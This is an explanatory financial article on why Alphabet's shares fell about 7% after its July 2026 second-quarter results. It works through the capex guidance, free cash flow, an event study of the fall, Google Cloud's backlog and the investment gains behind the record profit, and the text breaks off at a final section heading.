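# Why Alphabet's shares fell in July 2026 when it raised its capital spending plan and reported 82% cloud growth

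## What did Alphabet announce on 22 July 2026?

Alphabet, the American company that owns Google, published its results for the second quarter (April to June) on Wednesday 22 July 2026. Revenue from its cloud-computing business had risen 82% in a year. The same afternoon, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, most of it on computing for artificial intelligence. Its shares fell by about 7% the next day, their worst day in over a year, according to Fortune (2026).

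Growth of that size is normally good news for shareholders, and so is having more demand than the company can build for. Fortune attributed the fall in the shares to a change among investors, who for years had accepted heavy AI spending by the big technology companies as long as revenue kept rising, and were now becoming less willing to do so. That may be right, but judging it requires some knowledge of what Alphabet is buying and how accountants record the purchase.

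### What Alphabet sells, and why AI needs data centres

Most of Alphabet's revenue still comes from advertising. In its earnings release, Alphabet (2026) reported revenue of $119.8 billion for the quarter, of which $81.6 billion, or 68%, came from advertisements on Google Search, YouTube and other companies' websites. Subscriptions, apps and devices such as phones added $12.9 billion. Alphabet groups these products with advertising as Google Services. Other Bets, a separate group of ventures that includes Waymo's driverless taxis, brought in $0.4 billion.

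Google Cloud accounted for $24.8 billion, about a fifth of the total, up from 14% a year earlier. Its customers are mostly businesses that prefer renting computing to owning it. Some rent machines and storage. Others pay for tools to build and run their own software, or for finished applications such as Google Workspace, the company's package of email and office programs. Most pay by usage or by subscription. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly filing required by American law, also lists sales of systems built around the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Alphabet delivered the first of these to customers' own data centres in the second quarter. Much of what the cloud business sells uses Google's Gemini AI models. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), the published remarks of chief executive Sundar Pichai, names data analysis, cybersecurity and Workspace as examples.

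A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and network cables they need to run. AI models need data centres for both training and use. During training, thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Once the model is in service, every request requires a fresh calculation, so the cost of running it grows with use. Engineers measure that use in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word. On its call with analysts, Alphabet (2026) said that the programming interfaces developers and businesses use to access its models were handling about 22 billion tokens a minute (roughly 32 trillion a day), up from 16 billion a minute a quarter earlier.

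Training and daily use compete for the same chips, and Alphabet does not have enough of them. Pichai told analysts that the company first sets aside the computing power it needs to keep developing the most advanced models, then supplies Search, YouTube and cloud customers. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, said that demand was still outpacing supply even though Alphabet had greatly increased its capacity over three years. By management's account, then, Google Cloud cannot earn some of its potential revenue until Alphabet installs more machines. The company has to buy the machines before it can collect that revenue, and most of the financial terms in the dispute over Alphabet's shares concern this delay.

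### The financial terms, through an invented company

Barnfield, a small hypothetical company, rents out computing time. Every January it buys $10 million of servers, which last five years. In its first year, customers pay it $100 million, and it pays out $60 million for electricity, staff and rent. The remaining $40 million is its *operating cash flow*, the cash from its ordinary business. The $10 million spent on servers is *capital expenditure*, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last for years. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capex. Barnfield's is $30 million, which it can keep, pay out to shareholders or use to repay debt.

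To calculate profit, accountants charge a fifth of a server's price against revenue each year for five years, because a server bought this January will still be earning money four years from now. This yearly charge is called *depreciation*. Barnfield owns five batches of servers, one bought in each of the last five Januaries. Each batch adds $2 million to the year's costs, so depreciation is $10 million. Subtracting depreciation and running costs from revenue leaves an operating profit of $30 million. The *operating margin*, which is operating profit as a share of revenue, is 30%.

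Then demand for AI arrives. Barnfield buys $60 million of servers in its second year and $80 million in its third.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 125 | 160 |
| Running costs | 60 | 70 | 86 |
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 55 | 74 |
| Capex | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Free cash flow | 30 | −5 | −6 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| Operating profit | 30 | 35 | 40 |
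| Operating margin | 30% | 28% | 25% |

Over two years, Barnfield's revenue has grown by 60% and its operating profit by a third, but its cash has fallen. If it had $20 million in the bank at the end of the first year, it has $9 million at the end of the third. Of the $80 million it paid out in the third year, only $16 million has been deducted from profit so far. The other $64 million will be deducted over the following four years, whether or not Barnfield still has the customers.

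The value of the spending depends on the fourth year. If Barnfield stops expanding and goes back to buying $10 million of servers, and its customers stay, revenue holds at $160 million and operating profit is again $40 million. Free cash flow rises from minus $6 million to plus $64 million, and the expansion has paid off well. If some customers leave instead, and revenue drops to $120 million while running costs stay the same, operating profit is zero because Barnfield must still record $34 million of depreciation on servers it bought when business was better. The third year's accounts are the same in either case, so an investor can't tell from them alone whether the small negative free cash flow is a warning or just a result of growth.

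*Guidance* is a company's own public forecast. Barnfield might tell investors early in the third year that it will spend $65–75 million on servers, and a few months later raise the range to $75–85 million. Guidance does not bind the company, but investors use it to estimate future cash. *Consensus* is the average of outside analysts' forecasts. If three analysts expect Barnfield's revenue to be $150 million, $155 million and $160 million, the consensus is $155 million, and the $160 million that Barnfield reports is better than expected. Investors have normally taken the consensus into account before results come out, so a share price tends to respond more to the gap between the result and the forecast than to the growth itself, which is one reason a share can fall when a company reports excellent growth.

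The consensus forecast also varies by source, since each data provider averages a slightly different group of analysts. For Alphabet's second-quarter revenue, *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom* (Ortutay, 2026) gave an average forecast of $117.06 billion, while *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) gave $116.93 billion. Alphabet beat both by a little under $3 billion.

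Alphabet's quarter was much like Barnfield's second year. Its operating cash flow was $39.1 billion and its capex $44.9 billion, which after rounding left free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion. Operating profit still rose 30% to $40.8 billion. Depreciation was $7.1 billion, less than a sixth of capex, so most of the cost of the build-out had not yet reduced profit. But Alphabet's operating margin rose from 32% to 34%, whereas Barnfield's fell. Another difference is that taxes, hardware inventories and unpaid customer bills affect Alphabet's operating cash flow independently of capex. Most of Alphabet's $112.1 billion net profit came from a rise in the value of investments it had not sold.

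### The headline figures and the order of events

The first four figures in the table come from Alphabet's release. Ashkenazi gave the spending guidance on the call, and it is not in the release.

| | Announced on 22 July 2026 | Before |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $119.8 billion (up 24%) | $96.4 billion a year earlier |
| Google Cloud revenue | $24.8 billion (up 82%) | $13.6 billion a year earlier |
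| Capex, second quarter | $44.9 billion | $22.4 billion a year earlier |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | $5.3 billion a year earlier |
| Guidance for capex in 2026 | $195–205 billion | $180–190 billion in April |

The release and Ashkenazi's remarks both put Google Cloud's revenue at $24.8 billion, up 82%. SiliconANGLE reported $22.4 billion, up 64%, which considerably understates the quarter. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026) has the correct cloud figure but presents the old capital spending guidance of $180–190 billion as current, an easy mistake for a reporter who works mainly from the release.

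On 8 July, Alphabet (2026) told investors to expect written results followed by a conference call at 4:30 pm Eastern time on 22 July. Regular trading in New York ends at 4 pm, and companies commonly wait for the close so that investors have some time to read the results before the next full session. The results were out by 4:18 pm at the latest, when Cobb (2026) reported on them in *Alphabet Reports Double-Digit Revenue Growth for 12th Consecutive Quarter*. So for a while, investors knew about the cloud growth and the negative free cash flow but not about the higher spending plan.

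Ashkenazi gave the new capital spending range near the end of the prepared remarks, after going through the quarter's results. Both ends were $15 billion higher than in the range given on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) on 29 April. She said the increase was mainly because new capacity was arriving faster, to meet growing demand. Technical infrastructure makes up the vast majority of Alphabet's capex, and she said that in the second quarter about 60% of that spending went on servers and about 40% on data centres and networking equipment.

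Ashkenazi still expected capex to rise significantly in 2027, though she gave no figure. Alphabet also warned that free cash flow would remain under pressure, and that depreciation and the cost of running its data centres, including energy, would keep rising, which would hold down profit. In the third quarter it would also rent more computing power from other companies while it finished building its own, and this would modestly reduce margins.

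Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley, the first analyst to ask a question, asked how Pichai's view of the returns on AI investment had changed in a year, and what limits Ashkenazi was placing on spending in 2027. Pichai replied that the company had, if anything, become more optimistic. Ashkenazi did not name a limit, but said Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan then asked how the company meant to balance borrowing against selling new shares. That question would have seemed odd a few years earlier, when Alphabet had far more cash than it could use.

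SiliconANGLE reported that the shares were down more than 2% in after-hours trading that evening. Thursday 23 July was the first full session in which investors could act on both the results and the guidance. The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026) gives the closing price as $317.69, down 7.13% on the day.

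## How far did the shares fall, and how much of the fall was about Alphabet?

Most of the fall had already happened when regular trading opened on 23 July. The prices in the table are for Alphabet's voting class A shares (ticker symbol GOOGL). Its other listed shares, the non-voting class C (GOOG), trade at slightly different prices.

| New York time | Price | Change since the results |
|---|---|---|
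| 22 July, close | $342.09 | – |
| 22 July, evening | about $325 | nearly −5% |
| 23 July, early trading | about $322 | about −6% |
| 23 July, 1:25 pm | $320.81 | −6.2% |
| 23 July, close | $317.69 | −7.1% |
| 24 July, close | $319.74 | −6.5% |

The evening figure comes from *Closing Look*, a market newsletter by cappnotes (2026). SiliconANGLE reported a fall of just over 2% that same evening. After-hours prices can swing widely because few people are trading, so the two figures need not conflict. Both reports mention the higher spending plan, so neither isolates the reaction to the written results. The early figure for Thursday comes from *Alphabet's cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs*, by Soni and Sophia of Reuters. The early-afternoon price comes from *Stock Market Update* (2026), a running summary by the financial news service Briefing.com.

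The day's fall took about $294 billion off Alphabet's market value. The Wall Street Journal, in an article quoted in the forum thread *Tech stock wipeout* (2026), put the loss at more than $293 billion and called it the company's largest in one day. It was a record in large part because of Alphabet's size. A 7.1% fall worth $294 billion implies that the company was worth about $4.1 trillion the evening before. As a percentage, the fall was Alphabet's worst in a little over a year.

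The shares rose 0.65% on Friday 24 July. According to FN2's *Alphabet Q2 2026*, an automated summary of the results, the class C shares gained 2.6% over the next few sessions, recovering about a third of what they had lost on the Thursday. If the fall had been due to a misunderstanding, the shares might have recovered more quickly.

### The rest of the market on 23 July

| | Change on 23 July |
|---|---|
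| Tesla | −14.5% |
| Alphabet | −7.1% |
| Amazon | −4.6% |
| Meta | −3.4% |
| Microsoft | −2.3% |
| Nvidia | −1.5% |
| Magnificent Seven index | −4.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.2% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | −0.5% |
| S&P 500, equal weight | −0.4% |

The losses on 23 July were mostly among the largest companies. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies, and the Nasdaq 100 covers a hundred large companies, many of them in technology, listed on the same exchange as Alphabet. Both indexes give more weight to companies with a higher market value. The equal-weight version of the S&P 500 counts every company the same, so it is a better guide to how an ordinary large company fared. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for the close of 23 July reports that the equal-weight index fell just 0.4%, while industrial companies rose 1.8% and healthcare companies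 rose 1.3%.

The Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) all fell. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) noted in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* that an index of the group had its worst day since President Trump's tariff announcement of April 2025. The index fell 4.8%. Even without Apple, the companies' falls add up to about 33.5 percentage points, and a seventh of that is already 4.8. The index therefore seems to weight all seven equally, so Tesla's fall lowered it more than one might expect from a company much smaller than Alphabet.

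Reports differ on how many dollars the group lost. Fox Business' *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* gave $787 billion and credited Bloomberg. But the Bloomberg headline linked in Wittenstein and Vlastelica's article gives $797 billion, as does 财联社's *15个月来最惨烈一天* (2026), a Chinese news agency report whose title means "The worst day in 15 months". Since both figures seem to come from Bloomberg, the difference is most likely due to a revised story or a copying error.

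The Wall Street Journal's headline figure, $890 billion, is too far from the others for that. Each total is calculated by multiplying the fall in each company's share price by its number of shares, so it depends on which companies and shares the reporter includes. Including founders' unlisted shares or executives' unvested stock awards can change the total by billions of dollars. The Journal may also have counted technology companies outside the Magnificent Seven, since its headline refers to a "tech wipeout", but the line below the headline mentions only the seven. Alphabet accounted for between 33% and 37% of the loss, depending on which total is right.

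### What else was moving prices

Tesla reported its results on the same evening as Alphabet. Its profit was well below analysts' forecasts, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that 2026 would be a "massive capex year". *Stocks sink on Big Tech cash burn*, another Reuters report, by Delevingne and Jones, added that Tesla had burned cash for the first time in two years. The timing suggests that Tesla's similar news did little to make investors more nervous about Alphabet's spending. On Wednesday evening, when Alphabet was already down nearly 5%, cappnotes reported that Tesla was down only about 3%. Most of Tesla's fall came after most of Alphabet's.

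The war with Iran may also have pushed shares down. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran earlier in the year, and a lull in the fighting had recently ended. On 23 July, Brent crude rose 7% to $100.69 a barrel after Yemen's Houthi rebels, who are allied with Iran, struck two Saudi oil tankers in the Red Sea. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Brent oil tops $100 per barrel* (2026), an Associated Press report, explained that expensive oil adds to inflation and could hurt shares by pushing the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise interest rates. Traders put the chance of a rate rise the following week at 36%, up from about 12% a week earlier.

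Oil and interest rates can't explain much of a 7% fall. Higher rates can be especially bad for a company that is spending heavily now in the hope of earning more later, because they reduce what future profit is worth today. But the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by only a few hundredths of a percentage point that day, and the average company in the S&P 500 lost 0.4%. Airline shares did fall, with American Airlines down 8.4% despite good results, but airlines use far more fuel than Alphabet does. About two-thirds of Alphabet's fall had also happened by Wednesday evening, before oil jumped on Thursday.

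Another worry was cheap AI. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. The Journal's article described cheaper open-source systems as a threat to the leading AI laboratories, whose need for computing power is behind much of the big technology companies' spending. Lale Akoner of the trading platform eToro told Soni and Sophia that as computing becomes more available and models become cheaper, customers may see little difference between cloud providers, and providers may have to spend more for lower returns.

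That could well have made investors less patient with Alphabet's plans. But it had been a concern for some time, and it doesn't explain the pattern of losses on 23 July well. If investors had decided that AI would need much less computing power, chip companies should have been among the worst hit, but they lost only 0.5%. The chip index did fall 4.4% on 24 July, according to *Stock Market Update*, but Alphabet's shares rose that day. Alphabet's own plans complicate the comparison a little, since buying more servers would increase demand for chips.

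Some investors blamed a combination of causes. Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management, quoted by 财联社, called AI spending and the conflict with Iran a perfect storm. Daniel Skelly of Morgan Stanley told Delevingne and Jones that a correction in chip shares had made the market volatile before worries about spending and oil made it worse. Both explanations are reasonable for the market as a whole, but Alphabet fell about six times as far as the S&P 500.

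### How an event study separates the two

Economists use *event studies* to estimate how much of a share's move came from a company's own news. The first step is to choose a period short enough to contain the news and not much else. Alphabet published its results after the close on 22 July, so the natural choice is from that close to the next one. The shares fell 7.1% over that period.

The next step is to estimate what the shares would have done without the news. Researchers usually take the daily returns of the share and of a market index over an earlier period, often about a year, and fit a straight line through them. The line's slope, called *beta*, measures how sensitive the share is to the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 has typically moved 1.2% when the index moved 1%. The line's intercept, *alpha*, is the share's average daily return when the index doesn't move. It is normally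 small enough to ignore over a single day.

The *abnormal return* is what remains after subtracting the expected move:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

A beta of about 1.2 is a reasonable assumption for Alphabet. With the S&P 500 down 1.2%, the expected move was 1.2 × −1.2%, or about −1.4%. Subtracting this from −7.1% leaves an abnormal return of −5.7%. On this estimate, the market's decline explains about a fifth of the fall, and the rest, about $235 billion, was specific to Alphabet. The result changes little with a different beta, since 1.0 gives −5.9% and 1.5 gives −5.3%.

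The abnormal return of −5.7% on 23 July was much larger than those on the days before and after. On 22 July, before the results, the class C shares fell 1.24% and the S&P 500 fell 0.1%, according to that day's *Stock Market Update*, so the abnormal return was about −1.1%. On 24 July, the abnormal return for class A was about +0.6%. This comparison is only a rough check that the fall exceeded the shares' usual daily variation, and a full study would measure how widely abnormal returns varied over the earlier period. FN2 also found that trading volume on 23 July was 2.1 times its normal level.

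FN2 also found an abnormal return of −5.7%, but the match is partly a coincidence. It used the class C shares, which fell 6.9%, and subtracted the move of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, in effect assuming a beta of 1.

The choice of index affects the estimate more than the choice of beta. Technology companies dominate the Nasdaq 100, so it tends to swing more than the S&P 500, and Alphabet's beta against it should be closer to 1. The Nasdaq 100 fell 1.9%, so Alphabet's abnormal return against that index is about −5.2%.

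### Why the method probably understates Alphabet's part

Alphabet is one of the largest companies in each index, so its fall helped to pull both indexes down. Neither calculation corrects for this. If Alphabet made up 6% of the S&P 500, its 7.1% fall would have accounted for about 0.4 of the index's 1.2 percentage points, and the remaining companies would have fallen by about 0.8% on average. Using 0.8% instead of 1.2% in the calculation gives an abnormal return of −6.1%.

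Shares in Meta and Amazon also fell, and were both down about 3.5% in early trading on Thursday, before either had reported. Alphabet was the first of the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest computing infrastructure, to report that season, so investors used its results to guess what the others would report. Soni and Sophia attributed the falls to an expectation that Meta and Amazon would follow Alphabet in raising their spending forecasts, even though the payoff was lagging behind the spending. They also noted that Google Cloud was growing much faster than its larger rivals and might be taking customers from them. Amazon's shareholders therefore had reason to worry about Alphabet's cloud growth as well as its spending.

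An event study counts those falls as part of "the market" and subtracts them from Alphabet's. But if Alphabet's announcement caused them, subtracting them removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Tesla creates a similar problem, since its own bad results also pulled down the index and had little to do with Alphabet.

Using the equal-weight S&P 500 reduces all three distortions because a few very large companies hardly affect it. The index fell only 0.4%, which leaves an abnormal return of −6.6% if the same beta applies.

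| Compared with | Its move | Assumed beta | Expected move for Alphabet | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.9% | 1.0 | −1.9% | −5.2% |
| S&P 500 | −1.2% | 1.2 | −1.4% | −5.7% |
| S&P 500 without Alphabet (if 6% of the index) | −0.8% | 1.2 | −1.0% | −6.1% |
| S&P 500, equal weight | −0.4% | 1.2 | −0.5% | −6.6% |

The last figure may overstate the effect of Alphabet's own news. Technology giants make up little of an equal-weight index, and if rising interest rates hurt them more than other companies that day, Alphabet would have fallen by more than 0.5% without any news of its own. Alphabet's news was probably responsible for between about $215 billion and $275 billion of the $294 billion fall, the range between the top and bottom rows.

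The price of a hundred-year bond that Alphabet had sold earlier in 2026 also fell, dropping below 90% of face value for the first time on 23 July, 财联社 reported. Some of that fall reflects the general rise in interest rates. But the extra yield that investors demanded over a risk-free rate also rose, reaching 1.398 percentage points at one stage, and a general rise in rates does not by itself increase that extra yield.

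### Which part of the announcement moved the price

An event study measures the combined effect of everything investors learned during the period. On 22 July that included the strong cloud growth, the higher spending plan and the negative free cash flow. An abnormal return of −5.7% could equally mean that investors ignored the cloud growth and marked the shares down because of the spending, or that the cloud growth added 3% and the rest took off 8.7%.

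Journalists disagreed about the cause. Fortune (2026) blamed the negative free cash flow, Alphabet's first as a listed company. The Philadelphia Inquirer emphasised Alphabet's planned spending and doubts about whether AI would pay off. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet*, written after the shares slid on Wednesday evening, was more cautious: "There was no clear takeaway on exactly what investors didn't love." It offered the higher capital spending guidance as one guess, and also mentioned the negative free cash flow and an operating margin that had risen over the year but fallen since the first quarter.

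These explanations are hard to test against one another because they overlap. As with Barnfield's servers, higher capital spending reduces free cash flow first and the operating margin later, so an investor worried about any one of the three had some reason to worry about the others.

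## Was the quarter as strong as 82% cloud growth suggests?

Google Cloud did much better than analysts expected, but Alphabet's total operating profit roughly matched their forecasts. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) compared the results with the consensus from Visible Alpha, an S&P Global data service.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Result | Compared with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $119.8 billion | 2.2% above |
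| Google Cloud revenue | $24.8 billion | 10.0% above |
| Google Cloud operating profit | $8.8 billion | 26.3% above |
| Total operating profit | $40.8 billion | about the same |
| Total operating margin | 34.0% | below |
| Capex | $44.9 billion | slightly below |

Total revenue beat the forecast by $2.6 billion, and cloud accounted for about $2.3 billion of that. Cloud operating profit was about $1.8 billion higher than expected. Since total operating profit was close to the forecast, the rest of the company must have earned roughly $1.8 billion less than analysts expected.

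Most of that gap probably comes from a lawsuit in Sweden. Alphabet (2026) recorded a $2.1 billion charge in its quarterly filing after a Stockholm court ruled in favour of PriceRunner, a price-comparison service owned by Klarna. Of this, $1.5 billion was damages, which Alphabet deducted from Google Services' operating profit. Without the damages, Alphabet's overall operating margin would have been 35.3%.

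The damages also account for more than half of the fall in margin from the 36.1% that Alphabet (2026) reported for the first quarter. Google Services' margin fell from 45.3% to 41.8% between the two quarters, while Google Cloud's rose from 32.9% to 35.6%. The first-quarter margins for the two businesses come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals in the filing.

Kataria attributed the margin shortfall to faster spending on AI infrastructure. That may be partly right, because data centres are costing more to run. But depreciation was 5.9% of revenue in both quarters, so the purchase cost of the new servers and buildings was not yet reducing the margin.

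### Cloud growth without the chip sales

Cloud revenue had grown 63% in the first quarter, and analysts expected about the same again, so the acceleration to 82% was a surprise. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* gives a forecast of $22.46 billion, which implies 65% growth. SiliconANGLE's mistaken figure of $22.4 billion may be this forecast, copied in place of the actual result.

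Some of the acceleration came from sales of TPU systems, a new kind of revenue for Google Cloud. It earns revenue from a rented TPU for as long as the customer uses the chip, but when it sells a TPU system, it generally records the revenue for the hardware and software as soon as the customer takes control of the hardware. A few large deliveries can therefore raise one quarter's growth without raising the next quarter's.

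Alphabet has not published the value of its first TPU sales. Press reports put it at more than $1 billion. The table shows how fast the rest of Google Cloud would have grown, from revenue of $13.6 billion a year earlier, if TPU sales were worth different amounts.

| TPU sales in the quarter | Cloud growth without them |
|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | 74% |
| $1.5 billion | 71% |
| $2.0 billion | 67% |
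| $2.5 billion | 63% |

On the call, Alphabet (2026) said that cloud growth had accelerated "meaningfully" even without the TPU sales. If those sales had been $2.5 billion, the rest of the cloud business would have grown no faster than in the first quarter, so they must have been well below that for the statement to be true. If they were a little over $1 billion, the rest of the business grew 73% or 74%. Its revenue would also have beaten the consensus for all cloud revenue by about 5%, even if no analyst had expected any TPU sales.

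The growth rate also includes revenue from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google bought in March for $29.5 billion. The second quarter was the first to include three full months of Wiz's revenue, which Alphabet does not publish either. Every $250 million of it would lower the underlying growth rate by another 1.8 percentage points, so Wiz is unlikely to account for much of the acceleration.

TPU sales also use cash before they bring any in, because Alphabet has to build the systems first. Its inventories, which also include phones, grew by $6.7 billion during the quarter. If they had stayed level, free cash flow would have been slightly positive instead of negative $5.9 billion. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing TPU sales contracts in 2027.

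### Why the cloud business became more profitable

Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 20.7% to 35.6% in a year, mainly because revenue grew much faster than staff costs.

| Share of cloud revenue | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay | 40.5% | 28.0% |
| Other costs, including computing infrastructure | 38.8% | 36.4% |
| Operating margin | 20.7% | 35.6% |

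Employee pay rose by 26% while revenue rose by 82%, and this difference accounts for 12.5 of the 14.9 percentage points of improvement. Other costs rose by 71%, nearly as fast as revenue. They include Google Cloud's share of the cost of servers, buildings and energy, as well as the hardware in the TPU systems it sold.

The improvement is real, but it may be hard to repeat. Employee pay is now a smaller part of the total, so there is less to gain from spreading it over more revenue. Future margins will depend more on the cost of computing, and Alphabet expects that cost to put some pressure on margins from the third quarter.

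The 35.6% margin also leaves out much of the cost of the AI models that Google Cloud sells. Alphabet charges each business for the infrastructure it uses, but records the shared cost of developing its general AI models separately, along with some corporate costs. That category lost $5.8 billion in the quarter. Charging all of it to Google Cloud would reduce the cloud margin to 12%, though this would overstate Google Cloud's share, since Search and YouTube use the models too. The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a margin of minus 4%, so the improvement over the year would still be about 16 percentage points.

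### What is in the $514 billion backlog?

Backlog is contracted revenue that a company has not yet recognised. Google Cloud's backlog was $513.9 billion at the end of June, up from $108 billion a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings*. Most of the increase came in the first quarter of 2026, when the backlog nearly doubled to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet. It grew by a little over $50 billion in the second quarter. The year-on-year increase is slightly overstated because in the first quarter Alphabet began to include contracts of a year or less.

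Alphabet expects to recognise just over half of the backlog as revenue within 24 months. That averages about $32 billion a quarter, 30% more than Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter. Actual revenue could be higher, since customers can sign new contracts or use more than they have committed to. Pichai said existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. But revenue could arrive later than planned, because Alphabet can recognise it only after delivering the computing power, and it is already short of capacity.

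TPU sales contracts enter the backlog when the customer signs, and leave it as Alphabet delivers the systems. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how large these contracts were. Ashkenazi gave no figure, but said ordinary cloud contracts made up the "vast majority" of the backlog. In her prepared remarks, she had said only "the majority", and described those ordinary contracts as coming from a broad mix of customers.

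One customer may still account for a large share of the backlog. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has committed to spending $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Mishra (2026) wrote in *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* that this would be more than 40% of the first-quarter backlog. The Information relied on one anonymous source, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report. Anthropic declined to comment, and Google referred questions to Anthropic.

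If the whole $200 billion was still in the backlog at the end of June, Anthropic's share was about 39%. This is compatible with Ashkenazi's description, since many other customers could hold the remaining 61%.

The dates are harder to reconcile with the backlog. Mishra wrote that Anthropic signed an agreement in April for TPU capacity with Google and its chip partner Broadcom. A contract signed in April could not have been in the backlog at the end of March. In the second quarter, the backlog grew by only about $50 billion after Google Cloud recognised less than $25 billion of revenue, so the contract could not have added $200 billion then either. Either Anthropic had committed to most of the money by the end of March, or some of the $200 billion does not count as backlog, which excludes contracts that customers can cancel.

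Anthropic also seems likely to be a large buyer of TPU systems. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google is selling more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. This excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents.

### Is Alphabet paying for its own growth?

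Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. It first invested $300 million in April 2023 and has since raised its total investment to $13.3 billion, with commitments of up to $30 billion more (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*). Anthropic has in turn committed to buying at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud, about the output of five nuclear reactors.

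Critics call such arrangements circular. Alphabet invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends some of that money on computing from Google Cloud, which increases Google Cloud's revenue. Investors may then value Anthropic more highly, and Alphabet records the increase in the value of its stake as profit. Google supplies real computing power to earn the cloud revenue, but critics worry that this revenue may be less dependable than revenue from a customer that pays with its own earnings. If investors stopped funding Anthropic, Alphabet could lose part of its cloud revenue and part of the value of its stake at the same time.

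Alphabet's investments in Anthropic and its commitments to the company total about $43 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all of that with Google Cloud, it would cover only a little over a fifth of the $200 billion Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend. The rest would have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks the customers are real. *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted him as worrying that AI companies and their suppliers form an ecosystem that "is propping itself up". But he said there was "nothing circular" about the spending on AI by consumers and businesses, which was running at $120 billion a year, compared with nothing two years earlier.

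Luria's reply is a good answer to the claim that AI companies are only passing money among themselves, but it does not settle whether end users will spend enough. The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, account for more than half of the major cloud providers' backlog of about $2 trillion. Spread over five years, that would be more than $200 billion a year for computing alone, well above what all end users were spending in July. The two companies can pay it if AI spending keeps growing quickly. Otherwise they will need more money from investors, possibly including Alphabet.

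### Why the record profit said little about the business

Alphabet's net profit almost quadrupled from a year earlier, mainly because accounting rules require it to include gains on its shares in other companies even if it has not sold them. Only $0.3 billion of the quarter's $99.0 billion gain came from shares it had sold.

The gain came mainly from Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket company) and in a private company that Alphabet does not name in its filing. Roytburg and Constellation Research's *Google Cloud revenue growth in Q2 up 82%* both identify the private company as Anthropic, which fits the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $350 billion to $965 billion. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Ortutay's (2026) *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* attributed most of the gain to SpaceX, but Alphabet has not published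 how much came from each company.

Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Fortune in April that Alphabet could influence the value of one of its own assets. That influence is limited, because Alphabet can raise the recorded value of an unlisted company only when a transaction in the same or similar shares provides a price. But the gains are still a poor measure of how well Search or Google Cloud is doing. Alphabet also could not readily turn them into cash, because all of the $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares it held at the end of June were subject to restrictions on selling.

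Analysts forecast *adjusted earnings per share*, which leave out gains of this kind. Alphabet does not publish an adjusted figure, but a footnote in its earnings release contains the numbers needed to calculate one.

| | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | $112.1 billion | $9.11 |
| Gain on shares in other companies, before tax | $99.0 billion | – |
| Tax on the gain | $21.9 billion | – |
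| Gain after tax | $77.1 billion | $6.26 |
| Net profit without the gain | $35.0 billion | $2.85 |

Adjusted earnings of $2.85 a share were slightly below expectations. Ortutay gave the consensus as $2.88 and Constellation Research as $2.91, while another widely quoted average was $2.89. The shortfall was between 1% and 2%. A reader who compared $9.11 with any of these forecasts would have thought Alphabet had earned three times what analysts expected.

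The $2.1 billion charge for the Swedish lawsuit also lowered earnings, by about $0.13 a share if it reduces Alphabet's tax bill at the same rate as the investment gain increased it. Without the charge, adjusted earnings would have been about $2.98 a share, above all three forecasts. However, Alphabet has legal charges fairly regularly. Its spending on legal and similar matters was only $231 million higher than a year earlier, even with the $1.5 billion in damages, so the earlier quarter must have included large legal costs as well.

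Another cost, interest expense, was more closely related to AI. It rose from $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion in a year as Alphabet borrowed more. Interest does not affect operating profit, which helps explain how operating profit could match the forecast while adjusted earnings fell just short.

### How much of the fall the results can explain

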